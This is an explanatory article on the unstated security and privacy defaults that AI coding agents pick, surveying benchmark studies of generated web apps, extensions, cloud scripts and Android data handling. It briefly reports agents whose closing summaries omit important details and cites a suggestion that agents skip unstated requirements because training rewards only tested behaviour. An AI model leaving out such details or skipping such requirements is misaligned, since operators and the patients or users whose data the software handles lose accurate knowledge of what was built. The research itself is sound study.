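# Privacy and security defaults that AI coding assistants choose without telling the user

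## What a default is in generated software, and which defaults involve values

A default is the setting a program uses when nobody has deliberately chosen one. A new phone has a ringtone before its owner picks one, and a social network shows a user's first post to some audience before the user has opened the privacy settings. The makers set these values, usually expecting most people to leave them alone. Research on defaults predates AI coding assistants. *Setting Software Defaults* (Kesan and Shah, 2013) approached the subject from law and behavioural economics as well as computer science.

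A coding assistant is any AI tool that writes code from requests in ordinary language. A coding agent is a coding assistant that also edits files, runs commands and works through many steps on its own. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy in how people use these tools. At the lowest level, the developer approves every suggestion before it enters the file. At the second highest, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits the work, and a person approves only the finished outcome, which may be an app already running on a server.

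Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an agent and accepting the code with little or no review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025 with roughly that meaning. Jha and colleagues use it more broadly, for any development done mainly through natural language, however closely the developer checks the result. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing defaults, because it matters a good deal whether anyone reads the code.

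### Two sentences and ten open points

Suppose someone types this into a coding agent: "Make a web app where people can record the medicines they take and when they took them. Send them a reminder if they miss a dose." The agent builds the app. The person who asked for it (the operator, from here on) opens it, adds an aspirin, gets a reminder and is satisfied.

The two sentences still leave a lot open. They do not specify a retention period (how long the app keeps stored data before deleting it), access control (the rules for which users may read or change which data), or encryption at rest (scrambling data on the disk so that a thief cannot read it without the key). The table lists ten such points, each with two settings under which the app runs. "Patients" are the people who record their medicines in the app.

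| Open point | One setting | Another setting | Who gains and who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields collected | Medicine, dose, time, and an email address for reminders | The same plus full name, date of birth and diagnosis | The operator, and perhaps a doctor, gains from the fuller profile; patients bear the harm if it leaks |
| Retention period | Entries disappear after twelve months | Entries stay until the patient deletes them | A long history helps someone with a chronic illness; it also makes any leak years deep |
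| Closing an account | All data go at once | The data stay for another 30 days | The delay rescues people who closed the account by mistake; people who wanted out stay exposed |
| Log contents | Time, account number, error code | The full text of each request, medicine names included | The developer finds faults faster; a second copy of the patients' data sits in a less guarded place |
| Administrator access | Administrators see account status only | Administrators can open any patient's entries | Support gets quicker; patients depend on the administrator's discretion |
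| Public or private | Only the patient sees the list | Anyone with the link sees it | Relatives and carers gain; the patient loses if somebody forwards the link |
| Encryption at rest | The hosting company encrypts the whole disk | The app also encrypts each entry with its own key | The extra layer protects patients if someone steals a database login; a lost key destroys their records |
| Password storage | Salted hashes | Plain text | The operator saves a few lines of code; every user bears the risk of a leak |
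| Backups | None | Nightly copies that last 30 days | Copies save the records after a crash; entries that a patient has deleted live on in them |
| Third-party analytics | None | An outside company's script records page visits | The operator learns which screens people use; the outside company learns who uses a medicines app |

These versions look much the same on screen on the first evening. Ten choices with two settings each make 1,024 possible programs, all of which fit the two-sentence request. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts generally in a similar way, as the omission of essential requirements so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible."

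Data minimisation, which means collecting, sending, storing and keeping no more personal data than the purpose needs, favours the left-hand column in several rows. It is a reason to leave out the diagnosis field and the analytics script. It is less helpful for deciding about backups, because keeping the dosing history was the purpose, and losing two years of it also harms the patient.

The right-hand column of the table also shows that the risk often falls on someone other than the person who typed the request. An operator who builds the app for a support group gets the usage statistics, but a leak exposes the members' prescriptions.

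### Defects, single answers and trade-offs

Three quite different things can go wrong, or go unmentioned, in the medication app.

The app has an injection flaw because it pastes whatever the patient types as a medicine name into a database command. If an attacker types a fragment of database language instead of "aspirin", the database executes it and may return everyone's entries. This is a plain defect. No operator or patient wanted it, and the repair (sending the typed text to the database separately from the command) takes nothing away from either of them.

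Password storage is a setting rather than a mistake, because the app has to keep something it can check a password against. Informed people agree on how to do it. The app runs each password through a hash function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, and stores only the output. Before hashing, it adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that two people with the same password have different stored values and an attacker cannot look up the whole list in a table computed beforehand. When an assistant adds protection like this that the request did not ask for, it is called unprompted hardening. The operator loses very little by not being told about it.

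A default involves values when it trades one party's interests against another's, so that informed people could reasonably choose differently. One example is how long an app keeps its access logs. Suppose the app records who opened which page, when, and from which network address, and deletes each record after 90 days. If an intruder gets in, the log may be the only way to work out whose entries they saw. But the same log can also show that someone opened a medicines app at two in the morning every night for three months. Keeping records longer helps the investigation, but it also leaves more of a trail for patients who would rather not leave one.

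Informed people disagree about how long to keep such logs. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2021), recommends six months to a year and considers that enough in most cases. The legal news site Mondaq reports that CNIL uses the same range in a newer recommendation on decrypting employees' web traffic, and that keeping logs longer needs specific justification. Security specialists worry that logs are deleted too soon. The security vendor Blumira, summarising the official guidance *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, warns that default retention periods are often too short, that malware can sit on a network for 70 to 200 days, and that discovering an incident sometimes takes 18 months. A 90-day log would cover a 70-day intrusion but lose the start of a 200-day one, and even a log kept for a year would lose the start of an incident discovered after 18 months.

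*Users' Activity Logs* (2026) reports that most participants in its dataset found Google's default retention periods for account holders' activity histories longer than needed. This is weak evidence about security logs, which serve a different purpose, but it suggests that the people recorded in a log and the people who run it would choose different retention periods.

Good design can reduce the conflict. CNIL also advises operators to store logs separately from the main system, to allow access only when strictly necessary, and to avoid copying the personal data itself into them. A log that follows this advice exposes patients less, however long it is kept, but it still exposes them somewhat, so the number of days to keep it remains a choice.

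One workable test of whether a default involves values is whether a well-informed person could choose the alternative without making a mistake. Storing passwords in plain text would be a mistake, but keeping logs for 180 days instead of 90 would not. The result also depends on what the program is for. "Visible to anyone with the link" is an ordinary option for a recipe collection but a poor starting point for a list of someone's antidepressants. Even when a default involves values, some settings are still bad, such as keeping the access log forever in a folder open to the web. Data-protection law sets some of the limits on which settings are acceptable.

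Some defaults involve values that have nothing to do with data. When an agent picks a cloud provider, for example, that provider gains a customer. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models can favour particular cloud companies and can replace services in existing code without being asked. The analytics row of the table involves both kinds of value, since choosing an outside company also determines where patients' data go.

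### What makes a default silent

A silent default is one the assistant chose without telling the user in a way the user would notice. The last part of this definition is the hardest to apply, because whether a default is silent depends on the reader as well as the text. Three places where an assistant might mention the 90 days illustrate this.

An assistant can disclose a default in a code comment beside the setting, such as "logs kept 90 days, adjust as needed". This informs a developer who reviews the file, but not a vibe coder who never opens it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of twelve regular users of generative AI, describes one participant who asks for a feature, checks a few functions and carries on without reading the code. Comments that disclose defaults are probably common. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study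 of which tools a recent Claude model picks for a project, found that all 16 of the caches (stores for quick reuse of data) the model built by hand came with a written note naming Redis as the eventual replacement. The operator of the medication app would have to look for such a note.

The assistant might instead put the setting in a plan, which many agents write before they start coding. A line in a short plan is hard to miss, but even motivated experts can overlook one in a long plan. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system. Late in the project they asked whether all parts of the proof were finished, expecting a yes. The agent replied that one was not. The theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed that every reboot started with a factory-fresh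 disk instead of the disk as the crash had left it. The design document had included this assumption all along, as one bullet point among many low-level details, but they had not read the document in full. By the definition above, the choice was silent until they asked, even though the agent had written it down. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes the general problem as decisions "buried in multiple revisions of minimally structured plans".

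A warning at the end of the agent's closing summary is the hardest of these to classify. It is short and addressed to the user. I think the deciding factor for most readers is whether it contains enough information to act on.

An operator who reads "Logging enabled" doesn't learn about the 90 days or what the log contains. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much such reports convey. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks (failures, risks, decisions) and had a language model answer them. It answered 52.0% correctly from the agent's reports alone and 92.7% from the full record of the agent's work.

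Two human annotators examined a sample of the lost items, and by either annotator's weighted estimate, more than half were things the report mentioned without enough detail. Adding a bare mention to a report made no detectable difference to the answers, but adding the underlying evidence did. Xu and colleagues tested a model as the reader, and a person who skims will presumably do worse. So a closing line can reasonably count as disclosure if it names the setting, its consequence and where to change it, but a line such as "Some security settings may need review before production" does not.

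Assistants have other ways to keep users informed of these choices. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user before making a choice, such as "How long should I keep access logs?" A decision record is a lasting, editable list of the choices made in a program and who made them. The operator would have learned about the 90 days from either one, but both take some attention, which adds up quickly when a two-sentence request leaves ten points open.

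### How a default comes about

A plausible account of where the 90 days came from has five steps. Evidence supports parts of it, and other parts are closer to conjecture.

A default begins with something the user leaves out. People omit what they expect any competent reader to fill in, and *TestJack* (2026), which audits the tests used to grade coding agents, compares this to customers who never state the features they take for granted. People seem to leave out security requirements even when they know the risk. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in the first prompt, not even the engineers who had just described the relevant danger in the interview.

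The project may supply what the request lacks. Before the model writes anything, the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, standing instructions and checks, gathers material for it. Jha and colleagues write that this material usually includes source files, configuration and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where a team can write rules for every session. A hospital's team might put a data-retention rule there. Existing code also seems to influence the model's choices. In 13 of the 20 categories of tool that Amplifying examined, the model's top choice changed with the technologies the project already used. A brand-new medication app has no existing files to draw on, and it may also get less scrutiny. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they check less when an agent builds something from scratch, and one was "okay with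 letting the agent just run wild" for a demo.

When neither the request nor the project determines a setting, the model still writes one, most likely whatever was common in the code it learned from. The best evidence for this comes from tool choices. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found systematic tendencies in what models pick, and warned that non-experts may trust those picks too much and so reproduce outdated ones. It is unclear how far this finding applies to retention periods. Agents also write many components themselves. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 times on open-ended requests that named no tools, and custom code was the most common single answer. When an agent writes a component from scratch, there is no vendor to set its defaults, so the model chooses those too.

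Models often guess an unstated requirement correctly. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements on three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, describing products) and found that models met an unstated one almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases. The share rose to 70.7% for requirements about format and fell to 22.9% for those that apply only under some condition. What happens when a patient closes an account is a conditional requirement. When a new version of a model arrived, performance was also about twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The percentages are dated, since the models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks did not include building apps. The instability matters more here than the percentages, because an operator who rebuilds the app next year may get a different retention period from the same two-sentence request.

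The framework and the hosting platform then supply any settings the model's code leaves out. A framework is a ready-made structure for web apps, and it typically sets how long a login lasts. A hosting platform may keep request logs and backups on its own schedule. These are defaults in the old sense, chosen by a company's engineers for all customers, and they may not appear in the generated code.

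Last, the user accepts a program that runs. The fact that it runs is poor evidence about any row of the table. Passing tests may add little if the agent also wrote them, because, as *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) points out, the tests may rest on the same assumptions as the code. A practitioner interviewed by Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't", and once the code exists, it is hard to tell whether a setting came from the developer's assumptions or the agent's.

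Experiments could test each step. If the problem is that requests leave details out, adding one sentence about retention should change the code. If models repeat settings that were common in their training data, the same setting should recur across unrelated requests and differ between models. If users accept code without checking its defaults, they should fail to notice a changed setting in an app that otherwise works.

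The account may also be wrong about the model's role. *TestJack* raises the possibility that agents recognise an unstated requirement but skip it anyway, because test-based training rewards give no credit for behaviour that no test covers, and because harnesses often instruct agents to make minimal changes. In that case, the model would have left the deletion routine out of the medication app despite recognising the need for one, and changing its training rewards or the harness's instructions would help more than reminding it that patients close accounts.

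## Tests that ask for features and leave security open

The most direct way to learn an assistant's defaults is to request a feature without mentioning security and examine the resulting code. Hammond Pearce and colleagues did this in 2021 with GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. They took part of the American research organisation MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and wrote scenarios in which one of those weaknesses could easily occur. Each scenario was the beginning of a small program that Copilot had to complete.

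In a database scenario, for example, the unfinished program might need to look up a name from a web form. Copilot could write the lookup safely or with the injection flaw described earlier. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 89 scenarios produced 1,689 programs, of which roughly 40% were vulnerable. It also recounts an early test of ChatGPT in which 16 of 21 programs fell short of minimum security standards.

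Pearce and colleagues chose scenarios where a security mistake was likely, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable. The scenarios also left Copilot little to design, because whoever wrote the opening lines had already decided most of what the program was for and what data it handled.

Some security tests still use small coding tasks. The security company Veracode ran more than 100 models on 80 such tasks. Watson (2025), in *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini passed the security check on 72% of them, while other large providers had made little or no progress. But someone who asks for a medication app gets a whole program, and many of its defaults don't arise in a single function.

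### Whole back ends

The back end of a web app runs on a server, where it stores data and controls who can see it. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, describes 28 back ends, such as a forum and a shopping cart, for a model to write from scratch. Test scripts first check that each program works, and then other scripts attack it. A program counts as secure only if it works and every attack fails. Without the first check, a program that refused every request would count as secure. In the original results, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

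A run from October 2026 went somewhat better. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model wrote the 28 programs in FastAPI, a Python framework, from requests without any security reminder. Of these, 26 worked, and 17 of those also resisted every attack. When an agent did the work, 16 of 23 working programs were secure in FastAPI and 18 of 24 in Flask, another Python framework. Between a quarter and just over a third of the working back ends were still open to attack. With only 28 programs per run, the differences between the three runs are too small to mean much.

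Results from any fixed, public set of tasks may not carry over to other tasks, and the tasks may have been in the models' training data. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates new scenarios together with their tests. Its 40 new back ends reproduced the performance trends seen in BaxBench, so those trends probably aren't specific to the original 28.

### Features added to existing projects

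In another family of benchmarks, the assistant has to add one feature to a large existing project. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, SusVibes, from the histories of open-source Python projects. They searched for changes that had repaired a known vulnerability, went back to the version just before each repair, and had an agent remove the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, working from the vulnerable version so that the request could not reveal anything about the repair. The hidden security tests are the ones the project's programmers had added with the repair. Their example is a function that checks a password at login.

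SusVibes has 186 tasks, and a correct solution changes 175 lines on average. The best of the 12 combinations of agent and model was SWE-agent, an open research agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions also passed the security tests, so about four in five of its working solutions failed them. Across all 12 combinations, an average of less than 10% of solutions both worked and passed the security tests, according to conference slides by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026).

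These cases are hard by design, since a human programmer got every one of them wrong the first time. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how agents perform on ordinary features, but they do show that an agent often misses a security need the request doesn't mention, even when it can build the feature.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. The table combines the company's June 2026 leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), with two later posts by Compagna, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's.

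| Agent and model | Reported | Works | Works and passes security tests | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

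More than half of the working code in the September runs still failed the security tests. Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices, a hint that a vibe coder's request usually lacks. The results also depend on the harness. Fable 5.0 passed the security tests on 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code but on 29% in Cursor, a rival harness, as Compagna reported in *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026).

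Memorisation and copying can also inflate the scores. The repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and some agents can find them in a project's history or on the web. Compagna removes solutions that a checking process confirms as copied or recalled. This lowered the security score of Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cases.

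One task involves a default like those in the medication app. Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, once served its error log as a static file, and the web server skipped the login check for static files, so anyone on the network could read the log. The same mistake in a medication app could show strangers which medicines patients take. Fable 5.1 spent 38 steps reading the project before it changed anything, found that static files bypassed the check, and put the log behind a login. No other combination on the leaderboard did this.

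### Why agents miss a project's own rules

Access control is particularly hard to infer from a request. For *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Each task has a working attack to replay against the new code, but the request describes the intended behaviour and names no attack or defence. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4. When a model saw only the file it had to complete, 56.9% of its solutions worked, and 12.6% both worked and resisted the attack. On access-control tasks, 2.0% did both.

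A case from OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, helps explain the low figure. In the vulnerable version, any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The permission the page should have required appeared only in a different file, and neighbouring pages lacked the check or had a misleading one. When models saw only the target file, none of 18 attempts was secure. When they were also given generic security advice, one of 18 was secure. Models given this advice tended either to check only that the user had logged in or to require administrator rights, which would have shut out the clinicians who needed the page. When Yu and colleagues supplied the relevant code from the rest of the project, 12 of 18 attempts were secure.

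An agent can search the code for the relevant safeguard, but it seldom does. Across 1,305 recorded runs, agents came across the safeguard in only 27–36%, depending on the agent, and only 9% of their search queries named a security concept. When an agent saw the safeguard and used it, 34.5% of runs were secure, compared with 12.7% when it never saw one. This comparison doesn't prove that seeing the safeguard improved security, since easier tasks might make agents more likely both to find and use it and to write secure code.

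In a controlled version, Yu and colleagues added one piece of insecure code from the same project to the model's input and left the safeguard in place. The share of solutions that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they added irrelevant code of the same length. Existing code therefore seems to supply some of a model's defaults, including bad ones that nobody meant to pass on.

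### Six prompts to Claude Code and Codex

Each SusVibes task tests one feature for a known flaw. Of the existing studies, *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) comes closest to testing what an agent does with an ordinary app. In April 2026, Ong and Vikati had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build the same web app, in which users create jobs and upload data files for those jobs.

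The agents received six prompts in turn and worked on the same project throughout, so that each step built on the earlier ones:

1. Registration and login, with each user seeing only their own jobs.
2. Uploads of CSV or JSON files up to 50 MB.
3. Search, with at most 100 results per page.
4. An administrator role, which goes automatically to the first person who registers.
5. A receiving point for signed messages from an outside service, and a way to share a job by email address.
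6. Configuration for public use, including request logging.

The prompts specified the features precisely but not how to hash passwords, whether to limit login attempts or which libraries to use. Each agent built the app three times in FastAPI and three times in Next.js 14, a framework for TypeScript, for 12 sessions in total. Both agents had every permission, so they never had to ask for approval. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 test scripts, each with a fixed condition for passing, against the finished apps.

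Of the 33 tests, 25 checked requirements stated in the prompts, such as showing an error when an ordinary user opens an administrator's page. Claude Code passed 84.7% of these and Codex 83.3%. The other eight checked for security measures that the prompts didn't ask for. Claude Code passed 41.7% of these and Codex 39.6%. The table shows how many sessions passed each of these eight tests.

| Protection the prompts did not request | Claude Code | Codex |
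|---|---|---|
| Rejects "a" as a password | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hides whether an account exists | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Limits logins after 20 quick failures | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Blocks file names that reach outside the upload folder | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Copes with a negative page number | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Header: browser must not guess file types | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Header: other sites may not embed the page | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
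| Header: browser must use an encrypted connection | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The results of the individual tests are more informative than the percentages. Seven of the eight tests had the same result in all 12 sessions, so the difference between 41.7% and 39.6% comes from Claude Code rejecting a weak password in one more session than Codex did. Three of the tests concern security headers, which are short instructions a server sends with a page to restrict what the browser does with it. If Ong and Vikati had counted the headers as one test, both agents would have scored higher with the same code.

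The finding that none of the sessions produced a login limit also needs careful reading. Many companies block rapid password guessing in a service that sits in front of the app, such as Cloudflare, and Ong and Vikati say to read the result narrowly. But an operator who publishes the app without such a service has no protection against rapid guessing. In nine of the 12 sessions, the app also accepted a one-letter password. The agents hashed and salted that password properly, but that doesn't stop an attacker who tries "a" on the login page.

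### Libraries, built-in functions and hand-written code

The agents differed most clearly in how they hashed passwords. Claude Code installed the bcrypt library in all six of its sessions. Codex never installed it, and instead used PBKDF2 in Python and scrypt in Next.js, both of which come with the language's standard tools. All three functions are deliberately slow, so that someone who steals the hashes needs a long time to test guesses against them.

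Login tokens followed a similar pattern. After a user logs in, the app gives the browser a signed token that proves the user's identity in later requests. Claude Code always used a library to create and check these tokens, but Codex wrote that code by hand in at least two sessions. One hand-written Python version didn't check which signing algorithm a token named, so it lacked the usual defence against a token that names "none". It also compared signatures in a way that can in theory leak information through timing, though this is hard to exploit over a network.

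A software team could reasonably prefer either a library or hand-written token code that uses built-in functions, but a vibe coder would probably not know there was a choice. Every library is one more thing an attacker could take over. On 31 March 2026, someone hijacked a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of axios, a package with roughly 83 million weekly downloads. Using the built-in functions avoids this risk, but hand-written token code needs a review by someone who knows what to look for.

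### How much the framework decides

On FastAPI, Claude Code passed 96% of the tests for stated requirements in every session, and Codex passed 92%. On Next.js, their averages fell to 73% and 75%, and individual sessions ranged from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati report a 23-point gap between the frameworks, but that figure is for Claude Code alone. The gap is 17 points for Codex and 20 points when the two are averaged.

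FastAPI supplies several of the relevant parts ready-made. It has a component for the rules that tell a browser which other websites may call the app, and setting it up takes about four lines. In Next.js, the agents wrote these rules by hand and often got them wrong. FastAPI also rejects badly formed requests before the agent's own code sees them. When Ong and Vikati left out the six tests that FastAPI makes easier, the gap they measured shrank from 23 points to about 12. They attribute the rest to the agents writing weaker code without help from the framework.

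In some of the failures on Next.js, the agents did not do what the prompt said. The second prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files, but in two of Claude Code's three sessions the app accepted a Windows program. FastAPI did not prevent every failure either, since neither agent enforced the stated limit of 100 results per page there.

The choice of framework can change which protections an operator gets, and the agent may well have made that choice too.

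### Scanners that found nothing

Static scanners analyze code without running it. Ong and Vikati ran four of them (Bandit, Semgrep, pip-audit and npm audit) over the output of all 12 sessions, and none reported a problem. These tools look for known bad patterns, such as a password written into the code, and for packages with published vulnerabilities. A login page with no limit on attempts contains neither. Ong and Vikati found the problems only when they sent requests to the running apps.

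Yu and colleagues measured the same weakness on a much larger sample, comparing static analysis with real attacks on 28,984 working solutions. The static tools missed 40% of the solutions that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those that withstood them. Some of those flags may have been correct, because a program can resist one attack and still be open to another. Even so, a clean scan is weak evidence that a program's defaults are secure.

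### Weak points in the Amplifying study

Three sessions for each agent and framework are enough to establish a habit as regular as Claude Code's use of bcrypt, but too few to compare averages on Next.js, where Claude Code's sessions scored 60%, 92% and 68%. An agent that added no login limits in 12 sessions may still add them sometimes. If the sessions are alike and independent, an agent that adds them 22% of the time would still add none in 12 sessions about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

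The records also list all six Next.js sessions as functional failures but don't specify which functions failed. Because the prompts were cumulative, a login that broke in the first step could cause many later tests to fail. The Next.js scores therefore mix insecure apps with apps that didn't work, which BaxBench and SusVibes separate.

Ong and Vikati contradict themselves on whether Codex's PBKDF2 hashing passed their password test. They say in their list of limitations that it did, but elsewhere they explain the four-point gap on FastAPI partly by the difference between the two hash formats. The scores fit the second statement better. With 25 tests, 96% is 24 passes and 92% is 23. Both agents missed the limit on results per page, and password hashing is the only other difference Ong and Vikati mention. If so, Codex failed a test because of a choice that they call sound.

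Amplifying's slides for the study are also inconsistent about FastAPI's automatic documentation, which lists every address in the app and what each one accepts. This information is useful to an attacker. The slides say that neither agent disabled the documentation, but the table beside that sentence shows that the two human-readable pages were missing from Claude Code's app and present in Codex's. The machine-readable list was open in both. Claude Code probably switched off part of the documentation and left the rest. The slides also contain smaller errors, such as counts of token libraries that differ between the summary and the table of sessions.

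PBKDF2 repeats its calculation many times to slow down an attacker's guesses. Codex chose 210,000 repetitions with the hash function SHA-256, and a comment in the code sample describes this as the recommendation of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security. But according to Security Boulevard's *bcrypt vs argon2 vs scrypt vs pbkdf2* (2026), OWASP recommends at least 600,000 for SHA-256. The 210,000 figure is for a different hash function, SHA-512.

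Codex seems to have used one function with the number recommended for the other. Ong and Vikati accept the setting, saying it meets the standard of NIST, the American standards institute. But an attacker with a stolen database could test guesses almost three times as fast as with the setting OWASP recommends. Codex disclosed this default in a comment, but the comment gives readers a reason not to check it.

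The study also doesn't establish that the two agents are equally secure. They came within two points of each other on Ong and Vikati's tests, but on Endor Labs' leaderboard the same two pairings scored 21.8% for Codex and 10.6% for Claude Code. The leaderboard tests for subtle flaws in old projects, while Ong and Vikati mostly checked the standard parts of a new app, so an agent could easily do well on one and poorly on the other. Jha and colleagues complain that security studies of vibe coding differ in their terms, assumptions about attackers and evaluation methods, and they call for shared benchmarks.

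### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser. A file called the manifest lists the permissions it requests, such as permission to read cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. The manifest looks like an ideal place to observe defaults, because an assistant has to specify there exactly how much access the extension requests.

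The main study of generated extensions, *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tested how models handled access that an extension already had, not which permissions they would choose. The researchers wrote 140 prompts from the descriptions of extensions with known vulnerabilities and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They supplied the essential permissions from the original manifests, and their standing instructions asked for an extension that works "correctly and securely".

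Chrome divides an extension into parts. One runs inside the web page the user is visiting and has few privileges. Another runs in the background and can access cookies, history and bookmarks. The two exchange messages, and if the background part acts on messages without checking them, a malicious page can send it one and get private data back. Liu and colleagues used a static analysis tool to trace such routes through the code.

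Depending on the model, between 18% and 50% of the extensions were vulnerable. The highest rates for a single model were 83% in the login and identity category and 78% in the cookie management category. The most common problem was that an extension exposed browser data to code it had no reason to trust. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the extensions worked or whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerabilities, so these rates aren't comparable with the attack-based scores above. The models are also old, and it would take a separate test to measure how much access a current assistant requests when it isn't given a manifest.

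### Cloud configuration

The importance of defaults is even clearer in cloud services. Programmers often describe their servers, networks and accounts in text files, which a tool then uses to set them up. This practice is called infrastructure as code. A single line can determine whether a database accepts connections from the whole internet, whether traffic travels unencrypted, or whether a new account has administrator rights.

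Li and colleagues examined nine types of weakness in such files, including those three. They collected 148 existing scripts containing 229 weaknesses, had GPT-4 write instructions describing the scripts, and gave the instructions to various models. They then scored whether each model identified the weaknesses as it generated the code. The score, F1, combines the share of reported weaknesses that were real with the share of real weaknesses that the model reported. A perfect score is 1.

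General-purpose models from OpenAI scored between 0.416 and 0.592, and models specialised in code scored at most 0.303. CodeLlama, one of the specialised models, scored between 0.771 and 0.858 after extra training on examples that pointed out weaknesses. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the improvement suggests that whether a model points out a risky setting depends partly on its training.

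Li and colleagues also observe that a model often can't fix such a weakness without more information from the user. In their example, a script creates a database account and sets its password to "1234". The script needs a password, but the model has no information about where this user keeps secrets. It can either fill in a value without comment or flag the line for the user's attention.

### Whether the assistant mentioned the choice

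Tests of finished code are good at showing what an agent does when a request leaves something open. They can show that it makes a choice regularly, as with bcrypt, or that the choice depends on the framework, as with many of the security mechanisms in Next.js. They work best for plain defects and for settings on which informed people agree, because a test script needs a condition for passing. A script can check that the app rejects an unsigned message, but it has no correct answer to check against when the app keeps access logs for 90 days instead of 180.

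Ong and Vikati's sixth prompt asked for request logging, so the agents had to decide what to log and, at least by omission, how long to keep the log. None of the eight tests for unprompted hardening covered the log.

Most of these tests also don't show whether the agent told the user about a default. In the sessions without a login limit, the agent might have advised the operator to add one before launch or said nothing, and the score would be zero either way. BaxBench, SusVibes and the Amplifying study score only the code, not what the agent wrote to the user. Li and colleagues' test is the exception because it scored models on whether they pointed out the weakness.

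Recording whether agents tell the user about missing protections would not require new experiments on the same scale. Yu and colleagues already had the logs of 1,305 agent runs, which they searched for what the agents had read. Researchers could search such logs for what the agents told the user, and report how often the agents mentioned each missing protection in their closing messages.

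## Tests of how generated apps handle personal data

Security tests check whether an attack succeeds. Tests of how an app handles personal data need a different standard, because an app can ask for a date of birth it never uses, copy it into a log and keep it for ten years without anyone breaking in. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) used data minimisation as their standard. Because the principle is broad, they first had to turn it into specific things to look for in an Android app's code.

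### Ten ways to handle more data than necessary

Liao and Xing read the data-handling code of 1,114 open-source apps and sorted it into ten scenarios, each with one approach that uses personal data sparingly and a risky one that does the same job. The scenarios cover five stages of data handling, and an Android version of the medication app could mishandle data at any of them.

The first stage is permission. An Android app lists the kinds of data and hardware it may use in a manifest. The medication app might list access to the phone's contacts although no feature uses them, or ask for the user's location as soon as it opens. At the acquisition stage, it might load a carer's whole contact entry when it needs only the name. For transmission, Liao and Xing give the example of an app that saves a bookmark whose URL contains the user's email address. A carelessly written app sends the full URL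 to a server.

Five of the ten scenarios are about storage: what the app writes to its logs, what it lets Android back up, where it keeps encryption keys, whether it handles fingerprints itself, and whether it encrypts account data. One scenario, on the retention stage, checks whether stored data ever expires.

Liao and Xing then wrote detectors for the ten scenarios and ran them on 14,237 apps, each with at least 10 million downloads. The analysis finished for 9,875 of them. Most of the others were large apps that hit the ten-minute time limit. The researchers checked up to 30 flagged apps per scenario by hand and found that 77% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the scenario. They did not estimate how many cases the detectors missed.

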